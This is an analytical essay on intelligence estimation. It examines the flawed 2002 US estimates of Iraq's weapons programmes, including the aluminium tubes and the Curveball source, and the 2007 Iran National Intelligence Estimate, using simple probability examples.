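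Iraq had lied about much of this. In 1991 it hid nuclear documents and equipment from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. It disclosed far more in 1995, but only after Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of his weapons industries, defected. Analysts therefore had good reason to distrust anything Iraq told them. They did not know that Iraq had stopped its nuclear work in 1991 and destroyed its biological weapons soon afterwards. Saddam wanted sanctions lifted but also wanted to look strong, and he never convincingly showed that Iraq had disarmed.

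For most of the 1990s the agencies made cautious judgments about a revived Iraqi nuclear programme. They thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium) for a bomb, and in 1997 they admitted they could not tell whether Iraq had started. The UN inspectors' departure in 1998 gave Iraq an opportunity to restart the programme, but in December 2000 the agencies still saw no major steps towards doing so. Less than two years later, most of them thought there was "compelling evidence" of a revived programme. The main new development was Iraq's attempt to buy aluminium tubes.

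### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was seeking tubes made of a high-strength aluminium alloy, and they obtained samples from a shipment seized on its way to Iraq. Iraq usually asked for 60,000 tubes and sometimes for more than 100,000. The CIA concluded that the tubes were for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas very fast to separate the isotope a bomb needs. It thought ordinary rockets would not need such a strong alloy, such tight manufacturing tolerances or tubes costing up to $17.50 each.

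Analysts at the Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear experts, disagreed. They thought the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick for a good centrifuge. One told Senate staff that if Iraq really meant to build centrifuges this way, "we should just give them the tubes". The analysts calculated that Iraq would need 12,000 to 16,000 centrifuges made from these tubes to produce enough uranium for one bomb a year. Only Russia and the European consortium Urenco were known to operate more than 10,000.

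The tubes did, however, fit a rocket. Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996 that it used tubes of the same alloy and dimensions in its 81-millimetre artillery rocket. The army's National Ground Intelligence Center nevertheless judged it "highly unlikely" that the new tubes were for rockets, and this made the CIA more confident. But the centre's two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket.

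The other clues were weak too. An American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 a tube, even without the tight tolerances. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* reports that some engineers also pointed out that inexperienced rocket builders might demand great precision because they were copying a foreign design and did not trust themselves to change it. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications for that design, an Italian rocket called the Medusa, but the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

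All the agencies agreed that Iraq *could* use the tubes in centrifuges, and many analysts treated this as evidence that it meant to. They should have asked how much more likely Iraq was to order such tubes if it had a secret centrifuge programme than if it had only rockets. When IAEA inspectors returned in late 2002, they found that Iraq had 13,000 finished rockets and was making more, but many of its old tubes had corroded outdoors, and it expected to run out of good ones within 12 to 18 months. It would have needed new tubes whether or not it was building centrifuges, so the order was very weak evidence of a nuclear programme. The CIA rejected the inspectors' conclusion and still thought the rocket explanation was probably a cover story.

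The Iraq Survey Group also concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes, though it found some oddities. Iraq had made earlier rockets from less precise tubes, and just before the war it was accepting poorer ones from its own factories. The CIA was right that the strict specifications were strange, but the group attributed them largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and to engineers who feared their boss and wanted to seem to be solving the rockets' accuracy problems.

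### A majority that disagreed with itself

The Department of Energy still agreed with the majority that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme. It relied on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, activity by Iraqi nuclear scientists and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa.

None of this was strong evidence. The equipment had ordinary industrial and military uses. Many of the staff for a planned magnet factory came from an enrichment programme that used magnets, not, as the agencies wrote, from Iraq's old centrifuge programme. The story that Iraq had agreed to buy 500 tons of uranium from Niger was based on forged documents, one of which mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. It found a report from the Iraqi embassy in Nairobi, which had turned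 down a businessman's offer of uranium in 2001.

The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency said that they would not have judged the programme to be under way without the tubes. The majority therefore included agencies that found the other evidence insufficient on its own, and a department that found it sufficient but was unconvinced by the tubes. If each side had accepted the other's criticism, neither would have had grounds for its conclusion. A reader told only that "most agencies" believed Iraq was rebuilding its programme would not have known about this disagreement.

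The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research was the only agency to dissent on Iraq's nuclear programme as a whole. It thought that Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to acquire related capabilities, but that the evidence did not make a compelling case for a full programme. It therefore declined to predict when Iraq would complete work that the bureau did not see happening, and it called the African uranium claims "highly dubious". The bureau was closer to the truth than the other agencies, though even the limited effort it suspected seems not to have existed. Its recorded dissent covered only the nuclear programme.

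### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The most alarming claim about biological weapons was that Iraq was making them in mobile laboratories, which inspectors would struggle to find. Nearly all the information came from an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had sought asylum abroad. A foreign intelligence service interviewed him and passed the results to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated them in almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The foreign service would not let Americans question him. The agency's officials made no attempt to check his story; they thought of themselves as a "conduit" and left that work to analysts elsewhere.

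Analysts inferred a great deal from what he told them. The agencies had earlier estimated that Iraq could have biological weapons. In October 2002 they judged that it did, and that most parts of its programme were larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War.

There had been warnings about Curveball. An American who met him in May 2000 found him hung over and speaking excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service handling him had claimed that he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of his account. Satellite photographs showed a wall across the route that his mobile laboratories supposedly took, but analysts suggested that the Iraqis might have put it up temporarily to deceive anyone watching by satellite.

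Around the time the agencies finished the NIE, a representative of the intelligence service handling Curveball told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be making things up. The division chief passed this on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed that the agencies had other good sources. By December his staff were arguing that nobody should rely on Curveball. A CIA weapons analyst replied that Curveball's descriptions were detailed and technically accurate. They were, but a chemical engineer like Curveball could describe a workable laboratory without having seen one. The analyst prevailed, and Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated Curveball's story at the UN in February 2003 without hearing of the doubts.

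Three other people had each provided one report about mobile facilities. One later took his statement back. Another came from the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam. The Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it failed to withdraw his report, so analysts used it in the NIE.

The Iraq Survey Group found no mobile laboratories. Two suspicious trailers turned out to be for making hydrogen. Investigators learned that Curveball had lost his government job in 1995 and had been abroad during an accident he claimed to have witnessed. The CIA recalled his reports in May 2004.

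Curveball's story also affected the estimate of Iraq's chemical weapons. One senior analyst said that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme, until the reports on biological weapons changed their minds. They reasoned that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons, it was probably hiding chemical ones too. They estimated the stockpile at 100 to 500 metric tons, mainly from gaps in Iraq's accounts and its capacity to produce more.

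American analysts also thought that Iraq had added much of the stockpile in the past year, because satellite photographs showed lorries moving what looked like chemical munitions. The lorries were probably doing ordinary maintenance and supply work. The United States had also more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and the analysts did not know how much the coverage had increased. Some of the activity that seemed new may have happened before without being photographed.

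### What a second report is worth

The number of independent sources behind the reports matters much more than the number of reports, though almost 100 reports understandably seemed convincing.

Imagine 1,000 suspected states, of which 50 have a secret weapons programme. That is a base rate of 5 percent, roughly the share of the world's states that have ever built nuclear weapons. Suppose that a certain sign, such as a defector's report, appears in 90 percent of guilty cases and 20 percent of innocent ones. It will then appear in 45 of the 50 guilty states and 190 of the 950 innocent ones. The chance that a state with the sign is guilty is

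45 / (45 + 190) ≈ 19 percent

If a second, independent source reports the same thing, we can apply the percentages again. On average, about 40.5 guilty states and 38 innocent ones will have both reports, so the probability rises to about 52 percent. But if later reports merely repeat the first source, they appear in the same 235 states, and the probability remains 19 percent however many reports there are.

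Analysts often could not tell whether their sources were independent. CIA reports usually did not show whether a series came from one person or several. Foreign intelligence services shared reports with one another without naming the sources, which helps explain why so many Western governments seemed to have reached the same conclusion about Iraq separately. Even sources who have never met may not be fully independent, because two asylum seekers can have the same reason to tell officials what the officials want to hear.

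A starting figure of 5 percent is too low for Iraq, which had built chemical and biological weapons, used the chemical ones and lied to inspectors. If we start from 50 percent, one report raises the probability to 82 percent and two independent reports raise it to 95 percent. Analysts who already strongly suspect a country need only a little more evidence to become almost certain, so they have to be especially careful that the evidence is reliable.

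Analysts also have to be willing to count evidence against a weapons programme. The CIA told a senior policymaker that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors showed how well Iraq had hidden its mobile laboratories. This reasoning cannot be right, because if finding a laboratory would have made the programme more likely, failing to find one must make it less likely, although perhaps only slightly if the laboratories were very hard to find. The CIA's nuclear analysts said that only specific information from a well-placed, reliable human source could have led them to conclude that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. They had no such source, so in practice nothing could have changed their minds.

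### Did politicians push the analysts?

The official inquiries agree that the estimates were badly wrong, and the two American ones found that the agencies had failed to make clear how little they knew. The inquiries differ more over the role of politics, partly because they had different instructions.

In July 2004, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported finding no evidence that political pressure had caused the agencies' exaggerations. It blamed "group think", poor analysis and a shortage of good sources. But CNN (2004) and the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* reported that its members disagreed about the pressure. In Britain that month, a review under the former cabinet secretary Lord Butler found no deliberate distortion, though it thought the government's published dossier on Iraq had made the intelligence seem firmer than it was. Butler also noticed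 a tendency to overreact to earlier errors, which fairly describes what happened after 1991.

The WMD Commission was the most emphatic in finding that there had been no "politicization". The analysts had all told its staff that political pressure never caused them to change a judgment. But some of the evidence it gathered makes this finding seem too simple. A Department of Energy analyst denied that there had been pressure but conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. A senior intelligence officer described a climate in which war seemed inevitable. Two CIA analysts who pressed for corrections after the invasion had to leave their unit.

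Critics thought the commission should have investigated how policymakers used the intelligence, but it had no authority to do so, according to a passage quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) argues that without such an investigation nobody could tell whether the White House should have pushed the agencies harder or had already pushed them too hard. Researchers had argued in a January 2004 study, excerpted by the Carnegie Endowment (2004), that the sudden change in the estimates during 2002 suggested undue influence but did not prove it.

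The timing is evidence against political pressure as the main cause. The agencies had raised their estimate of Iraq's biological programme in 2000, before Bush took office, and the CIA had adopted its theory of the tubes in 2001. The State Department's analysts also dissented in the same political climate. Pressure better explains why doubts had so little effect later, when the administration was preparing for war and a cautious analyst had little to gain by objecting. Analysts told the commission that the approach of war made them lean towards the worst case, since American troops would soon have to face whatever weapons Iraq had. They did not explain this in the NIE.

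Politicians and officials also made the estimates sound more certain in public. The classified NIE began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, but the published version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), omitted the words "we judge that". Officials played down the dissents about the tubes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. Senator Jay Rockefeller told the Senate in 2008 that its intelligence committee had concluded that the administration repeatedly presented unsubstantiated intelligence as fact (Congressional Record).

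The British inquiry under Sir John Chilcot, which reported in 2016, reached a similar view of Tony Blair's government. It concluded that the government had presented its judgments about the threat with unjustified certainty, though it found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the text of the dossier. It also found that neither intelligence officials nor policymakers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had the weapons.

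### Would better analysis have changed the answer?

The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the failure in a 2006 article and in his book *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), thought the inquiries expected too much. In his view, better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have reversed their conclusion. Saddam had owned these weapons, obstructed inspectors and endured years of sanctions, which was easier to explain if he was hiding something than if he had no weapons left.

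For chemical and biological weapons, Jervis seems right. Without Curveball, the agencies would probably have gone back to judging that Iraq could have biological weapons and might be making them. They would have been less sure about chemical weapons too. It is hard to imagine them telling the president that Iraq had secretly destroyed everything, because hardly anyone outside Saddam's circle knew it had.

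His argument is weaker for the nuclear programme, which was the most important part of the case for war. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency said they would not have reached their conclusion without the tubes, and a competent comparison with Iraq's own rockets, using facts available in 2002, would have removed the tubes as evidence. The State Department's analysts had the same information as everyone else and declined to conclude that Iraq had a full programme. Better analysis could well have made theirs the majority view, in which case there would have been no forecast of a bomb by 2007 to 2009.

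A loss of certainty can matter even when an active programme remains probable. Suppose, for illustration, that Iraq's history alone justified a 60 percent chance of such a programme. The tubes would have raised this to 87 percent if they were as informative as the sign in the earlier example, but left it at 60 percent if they were worthless as evidence. The chance that there is no programme is 13 percent in the first case and 40 percent in the second, so a government has much more reason to wait for better evidence in the second.

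Jervis's argument applies best to October 2002, when there were no inspectors in Iraq. They returned the next month and gathered better evidence. By March 2003, the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, had reported no evidence that the tubes were for anything except rockets. If the inspectors would have missed a real nuclear programme half the time, their failure to find one should have lowered the probability of a programme from 60 to 43 percent. If they would have missed it one time in five, the probability should have fallen to 23 percent. The agencies could have reached a defensible conclusion in October and still have had to abandon it before the invasion.

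### How typical was Iraq?

People remember intelligence estimates that go badly wrong, so Iraq may make intelligence work seem less accurate than it usually is. The best evidence on ordinary intelligence work comes from the Canadian study that Friedman cites, *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which checked 1,514 forecasts that a strategic intelligence unit made between March 2005 and December 2011. Each forecast had a numerical probability, and experts on the subject determined what had happened.

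In 94 percent of cases, the Canadian analysts gave a probability above 50 percent to an event that happened or below 50 percent to one that didn't. Someone who always gave the more common answer would have been right only about 60 percent of the time. The analysts' forecasts explained 76 percent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 percent for the best forecasters in a study of political experts by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The analysts' main fault was too much caution. Events they considered likely happened even more often than they expected, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. They were most cautious on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers.

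In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, the same researchers collected 3,622 forecasts and scored the 2,013 that used codable words such as "likely". Again, accuracy was very good and the analysts were underconfident. Forecasts the agencies presented as key judgments did as well as the rest, so the good results do not seem to come mainly from easy questions.

These results are encouraging, but most of the forecasts differed from the questions about Iraq. A typical one concerned whether either of two countries would decide to start a war in the next six months, and within a year or so it was clear whether the analysts had been right. In Iraq, analysts had to judge whether weapons already existed in a country whose government was good at hiding things, with no prospect of a clear answer without inspections or an invasion. The main results also exclude about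 20 percent of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were ambiguous. Mandel and Barnes showed that counting these as uncertain made little difference to the overall score, but forecasts about a suspected weapons programme would often fall into this group.

The record on nuclear programmes is more mixed. Three weeks after the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, CIA analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The agencies underestimated Iraq's programme in 1990 and overestimated it in 2002. Friedman noted that American proliferation estimates improved over time, which suggests that analysts can learn. However, the lesson they took from 1991 made them worse at judging Iraq.

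Statistical models do not easily resolve this uncertainty. Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan reviewed the academic research in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (2009) and warned against relying on it for forecasts. Few states have ever tried to build nuclear weapons, and scholars disagree about which ones did and when they started. The right base rate is also difficult to choose, because Iraq in 2002 belonged to several groups. Few of the world's states have built a bomb, but the proportion is much higher among those that, like Iraq, had already run a secret bomb programme. Iraq also belonged to a much smaller group of states whose programmes had been wrecked by bombing and inspections, and that group had hardly any other cases.

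According to the Arms Control Association, the WMD Commission acknowledged in 2005 that American intelligence on the weapons programmes of Iran and North Korea was not much better than it had been on Iraq's.

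## Estimating intent: the 2007 reversal on Iran

In May 2005 US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran "currently is determined to develop nuclear weapons". In November 2007 they judged, again with high confidence, that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the fall of 2003, more than a year before the 2005 judgement. They now said they did not know whether Iran intended to build a bomb, but their estimate of how soon it could make enough uranium for one had hardly changed.

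*CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013) reconstructs how this happened from public documents and interviews with the officials involved. The CIA published the study.

### The draft and the rewrite

In August 2002 an Iranian dissident group revealed that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had repeatedly failed to report nuclear material and activities. In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and accept tighter inspections. It started enriching again in January 2006, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions that December.

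The National Intelligence Council decided in late 2006 to update its assessment. Congress, where some members feared that the Bush administration was preparing for war, also demanded an estimate. In early June 2007, Thomas Fingar, the council's chairman, received a draft that needed only the approval of the agency heads. He later wrote that its judgments were essentially those of 2005.

Then the agencies began to make sense of new intelligence that they had spent years trying to get. They have never said publicly what it was. Iran Watch's *U.S. National Intelligence Estimate on Iran Concludes that Iran's Nuclear Weapon Effort* (2007) reports that the evidence behind the estimate ranged from a set of Iranian drawings to intercepted calls between military commanders. The analysts reviewed all the evidence, old and new, and worried especially that Iran had planted the new material. Fingar and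 Bruno's *Fingar*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that three teams checked for deception and found none. The final text had 140 pages and about 1,500 source notes, and an annex set out other possible explanations of the new information. The analysts took much more care than their predecessors had taken over Iraq in 2002.

The agency heads met on November 27. They put the halt in the first sentence because their new rules required analysts to highlight any changed judgment. They also decided to keep the whole document secret. Bush overruled them within a week, partly because he expected a leak. Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, pointed out that the 2005 conclusion was already public, so Congress would accuse the White House of hiding the new one. On December 3 the government released the key judgments, about three pages written for officials who already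 knew the subject.

### What the agencies judged

| Judgment | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Until fall 2003, Iranian military bodies were working on nuclear weapons under government direction | High |
| Iran halted its nuclear weapons programme in fall 2003 | High |
| The halt lasted at least several years | High |
| Iran halted mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure | High |
| Iran had not restarted the programme by mid-2007 | Moderate |
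| At a minimum, Iran was keeping open the option of nuclear weapons | Moderate to high |
| Iran could have enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb by late 2009 at the earliest, but this was very unlikely | Moderate |
| Iran would probably be able to make enough at some time between 2010 and 2015 | Moderate |

The estimate included two reservations. The Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered Iran's entire weapons programme. The State Department's analysts thought Iran was unlikely to be able to make enough uranium for a weapon before 2013.

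The agencies had high confidence that Iran halted its nuclear weapons program in 2003, but less confidence that the program was still halted four years later. They judged that Iran was at least keeping open the option of building a weapon, but they did not know whether it then intended to build one, which is what a government considering preventive force most needs to know.

### The footnote

To make a usable nuclear weapon, a country needs enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium, a device to detonate it, and a means of delivery. In a footnote to the first sentence of the 2007 estimate, the agencies defined Iran's "nuclear weapons program" as its work on weapon design and its covert uranium conversion and enrichment. They left out the enrichment that Iran had declared to inspectors and described as civil.

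This left out the slowest part of building a bomb, which is obtaining the nuclear material. *Understanding the NIE* (Squassoni, 2007) notes that analysts generally expect a state to finish a weapon within six months of obtaining the material. Iran could therefore stop designing warheads for years without much delaying its first bomb, provided it kept improving its centrifuges. It installed many more at Natanz in 2007. Most readers would take "nuclear weapons program" to mean everything that was bringing Iran closer to a bomb, and on that reading the first sentence was false.

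*The Iran National Intelligence Estimate* (Phillips, 2008) collects the American critics' objections. James Schlesinger, a former CIA director and defence secretary, complained that the agencies' definition of a weapons programme left out the main cause of international alarm. Phillips adds that Natanz had once been secret. Work that would have counted as part of a weapons programme before 2002 became civil work once Iran was caught and declared it.

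The distinction had some logic. The agencies thought that if Iran made uranium for a bomb, it would probably do so at a secret site, because inspectors were watching the declared one. But engineers who have learned to run centrifuges at Natanz can run them somewhere else. The footnote accurately described what had stopped, but it gave readers a poor idea of how worried they should be. Fingar conceded in the interview that he would have explained that Iran was still working on both the material and the missiles if he had expected the text to be released. Treverton thinks the text should have opened with a prominent warning about what it did not cover.

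### The effect on force and sanctions

A month before the estimate's release, Bush had warned that the Iranian threat could lead to "World War III". *How an Iran War Was Averted* (Common Dreams, 2016) quotes his memoir, in which he complained that the estimate had tied his hands militarily. He asked how he could have explained bombing the nuclear facilities of a country that his own agencies said had no active weapons programme.

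Bush may have exaggerated how free he was to attack Iran before the estimate. Time magazine reported that about a year earlier the Joint Chiefs of Staff had told him they opposed bombing Iran. They expected Iran to retaliate against American troops in Iraq, close the Strait of Hormuz to oil tankers and sponsor terrorist attacks in the United States. The estimate removed the best public justification for an attack that his commanders already opposed.

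The estimate also made it harder to win support for sanctions. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called it a "great victory", and Bush noted that European, Russian and Chinese enthusiasm for new measures had faded. This was awkward, because the agencies had credited international pressure with the halt. The damage was temporary. The Security Council adopted two more resolutions on Iran in 2008 and another in 2010, according to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015).

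Fingar denied that the analysts had meant to limit the president's options. In remarks quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Fingar on the 2007 Iran NIE* (2009), he said they had meant to tell policymakers that little time remained but that diplomacy, or something else short of force, might work. Before 2007, he said, the agencies had thought only force could stop Iran. If Iran had given way to pressure once, that was a good reason to reconsider.

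### Was the halt real?

Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, accepted that Iran had apparently stopped its military programme for a time in 2003 but thought Iran had since restarted it. A spokesman for Prime Minister Ehud Olmert argued that only a weapon could explain Iran's spending. An anonymous British official quoted by Phillips suspected that Iranians who knew the Americans were listening had lied on the telephone.

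Others suspected the analysts. John Bolton, Bush's former ambassador to the UN, said that some of them were ex-diplomats presenting their old policy views as intelligence. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, had already made the two officials whom critics blamed spend several afternoons defending the estimate. He told them to prove it, "And they did." Arms Control Wonk's *NIE on Iran's WMD Programs* (2007) discusses an earlier complaint of this kind, that the 2005 estimate had understated the danger to leave time for diplomacy.

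American officials stood by the main conclusions for years. General Ronald Burgess, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, said in 2010 that the conclusions still held. In January 2012 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was keeping open the option to build a nuclear weapon and that the agencies did not know whether it would eventually decide to do so.

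The IAEA gave critics some support in 2010 by reporting that weapons-related work had apparently continued beyond 2004, according to a newspaper account quoted in the Washington Examiner's *What Will It Take to Kill the 2007 National "Intelligence" Estimate*. In its more detailed final assessment, in December 2015, the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive device until the end of 2003. Some later activities, including computer modelling of a nuclear device between 2005 and 2009, were not part of a coordinated effort. The inspectors called the modelling incomplete and fragmented. None of the work had gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills and technology. The inspectors had no credible sign of such work after 2009.

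This supports the 2007 estimate on its main point and contradicts Iran's continued denial that it had ever had a coordinated weapons programme. But modelling a bomb is weapon design, which the footnote included in the programme, so "halted" was too strong. Goodman and Bowen (2008), in *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"*, had suggested "suspension" instead. The Energy Department's reservation about whether the *entire* programme had stopped also looks justified.

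The IAEA's findings are not conclusive. Much of its information came from member states, so it may have relied on some of the same sources as the Americans. The agency also reported that Iran's building work at a suspected test site had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there. *Questions Remain in "Final" Report on Iran's Alleged Weapons Work* (Chin and Lincy, 2015) stresses how much was still unresolved. Even so, nothing in the IAEA's assessment supports Barak's belief that Iran had resumed an organised programme.

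### Judging by capability alone

Some critics thought the agencies should not have relied on intent. In JCFA's *Decoding the U.S. National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2007), the Israeli political scientist Gerald Steinberg argued that intentions "can only be guessed" and that the guesses often reflect the guesser's biases. He wrote that Israel, as the most likely target, could not risk underestimating the danger, so it would treat Iran as a nuclear weapons state once Iran had the technology to make enough material for a bomb. Bush reasoned similarly the day after the estimate's release, warning that Iran could transfer what it learned to a secret programme, according to PBS's *U.S. Policy on Iran Under New Scrutiny After Weapons Report*.

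Steinberg is right that intent is harder to estimate. Squassoni agrees, because very few people in a country with a secret programme know its real plans, and American intelligence is better at finding equipment than at learning what leaders think. But she also points out that Japan has everything it would need to build nuclear weapons and no intention of doing so.

An analyst who ignores intent in effect assumes that the rival is certain to want the weapon. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a rival could build a bomb within five years, and a 40 percent chance that, once able, it would build one and threaten others with it. The chance of a real threat is then 32 percent, but an analyst who judges by capability alone would put it at 80 percent. Under the 40 percent threshold from the earlier example, which counted the losses of people in the target country, the attacker would then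 use force instead of holding back.

Israel's vulnerability is a good reason for a lower threshold, because a nuclear attack would do it enormous harm, but that vulnerability isn't evidence that Iran is more likely to build a bomb. A government that lowers its threshold because of the potential harm, and also assumes the worst about intent for the same reason, counts the harm twice.

Capability forecasts also depend partly on guesses about intent, because how soon a state can build something depends on how hard it is trying. Goodman and Bowen describe how, from the mid-1990s, American agencies kept estimating that Iran could have a bomb in five to ten years. The 2005 estimate reportedly assumed that Iran was moving at full speed with no major technical obstacles. If the agencies' 2007 assessment was right, Iran had already stopped work on the weapon itself by 2005.

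The best argument for watching capability is that agencies may be slow to detect a change in intent. They needed more than three years to discover that Iran had halted its weapons program. If a restart took as long to notice, a state that already had the fissile material could finish a bomb well before anyone knew it had decided to build one. A restart may be easier to spot than a halt, because people have to make purchases and resume work, but the agencies admitted that they could not be sure of catching one quickly. The closer a rival is to having the material, the less an attacker can rely on detecting that decision in time.

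### A decision nobody has made yet

Treverton distinguishes puzzles, which have answers that somebody knows, from mysteries, which have no answer yet. How many centrifuges Iran had and whether its engineers had stopped designing warheads were puzzles. Whether Iran would eventually build a bomb may have been a mystery in 2007, because if its leaders had not yet decided, even a spy among them could not have reported the decision. The agencies determined that warhead design had stopped in 2003, and many readers thought they had also determined whether Iran would build a bomb.

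An undecided leadership will respond to events, including threats from the state that is trying to judge its intent. The agencies inferred from the halt that Iran weighed benefits against drawbacks, and they attributed the halt to the international pressure that followed the exposure of its secret work. Others attributed it to military pressure. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2007) noted that Iran faced no economic sanctions in 2003. The Iran scholar Farideh Farhi told NPR that the only American pressure on Iran had been the invasion of Iraq, so fear of military action must have caused the change. Henry Kissinger made much the same point about the timing.

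Goodman and Bowen show why the timing of Iran's 2003 halt in weapons work cannot establish its cause. That year inspectors were closing in on evidence of military work, and European governments were tying a trade agreement to the nuclear issue. The invasion of Iraq would have frightened Iran, but it also removed Saddam Hussein, whose own weapons programmes had given Iran a major reason to want a bomb. If fear of invasion caused the halt, then an estimate that made an attack less likely also weakened Iran's reason to hold back. If the fall of Saddam caused it, new American threats might have given Iran a new reason to resume.

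The expected-cost rule treats the probability of a threat as a fixed number, which it isn't if an attack can change the rival's mind. Return to the example in which the harm is 1,000, force costs 50 and has an even chance of working, and the threat has a 20 percent chance of being real. Holding back has an expected cost of 200 and attacking one of 150. Now suppose that a failed attack convinces the rival's leaders that only a bomb will keep them safe, and the 20 percent becomes 60. The expected cost of attacking is then

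50 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 350

Holding back is now much better. Attacking is the worse choice if a failed strike would raise the probability above 30 percent. An attacker therefore has to estimate what the rival would want after being bombed, and evidence about what it wants now may be little help.

### What leaders and agencies look at

Political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied which signs people actually use to judge an enemy's intentions. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) compares British views of Nazi Germany with American views of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan, using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. Many theorists expect governments to look for actions whose burdens or risks a bluffing state would not accept, such as an invasion or a binding treaty. Others expect them to look at military strength.

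Yarhi-Milo found that leaders relied heavily on their existing beliefs and personal impressions. Neville Chamberlain trusted his own reading of Hitler. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped persuade him that Soviet aims had changed, but his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, saw the same Soviet concessions and did not change his mind. Some leaders did change their views when an adversary took actions that had serious consequences for itself. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan transformed Carter's view of the Soviets, but his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still thought they were merely opportunistic.

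Intelligence agencies mostly counted weapons, because they had the expertise and weapons are easier to track than intentions. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but war began in September 1939. Counting weapons did not always mislead, since the British military attaché in Berlin used similar reasoning in November 1938 to predict war the following autumn. Yarhi-Milo also found circular arguments in the American estimates. Analysts forecast Soviet forces from assumptions about Soviet intentions, then used the forecasts as evidence of those intentions.

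She did not try to establish who had judged the enemy correctly, so a president cannot use her findings to decide whom to believe. But they do suggest that a leader who already distrusts a rival will probably not change his mind because of an intelligence estimate, even a good one. In 2007 the usual roles were partly reversed. The agencies lowered their estimate of Iran's determination while its stock of centrifuges grew, and politicians pointed to the centrifuges. Bush wondered in his memoir whether the analysts had overcorrected for Iraq. Later evidence mostly doesn't support that suspicion, though it was reasonable given how they had overcorrected after 1991.

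### Two ways of conveying uncertainty

In an appendix, Treverton contrasts two ways of presenting an estimate, which he names after two military thinkers of the Napoleonic era. Antoine-Henri de Jomini treated strategy as a set of problems with definite solutions. An analyst in his tradition looks for the right answer, gives a best estimate and regards any large remaining uncertainty as a sign of poor work. Carl von Clausewitz thought chance was unavoidable in war, which he compared to a game of cards. An analyst who follows him sets out the range of possible outcomes and their probabilities, and takes an unlikely outcome seriously if it would matter a great deal.

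Treverton thinks most American estimates follow Jomini, even though intelligence officers talk like Clausewitz. He cites Friedman and Zeckhauser's review of 379 declassified estimates, which found only one clear exception, a 1990 estimate on the crisis in the Soviet Union. Its analysts put four scenarios for the next year on a single page, gave each a rough probability and discussed the most likely one at no greater length than the others.

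The 2007 key judgments stated confidence levels very carefully but gave few probabilities where they mattered most. The agencies assessed "with moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its programme. A reader could not tell whether this meant a 5 percent or a 35 percent chance of a secret restart. If the threshold for force is 10 percent, a 5 percent chance would be too low to justify an attack, but a 35 percent chance might be enough.

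Hadley suggested a different remedy to Treverton, a pie chart with a slice for each thing the government wanted to know. Each slice would be sized by its importance and marked to show how much the agencies knew about it. The slice for weapons design would have been smaller than the one for enrichment. The chart would have corrected the impression left by the first sentence, but it would not have supplied the missing probability.

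Treverton wonders whether busy officials would tolerate a page of scenarios, and proposes trying the format on a few important and very uncertain estimates. Iran would have been a good candidate. The analysts could have given separate probabilities that Iran would build a bomb if the pressure continued, if it eased, and if the United States attacked. The last would have been the hardest to produce, because intelligence estimates seldom cover American military plans.

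## How leaders used the estimates: Syria in 2007, Iran in 2025 and 2026

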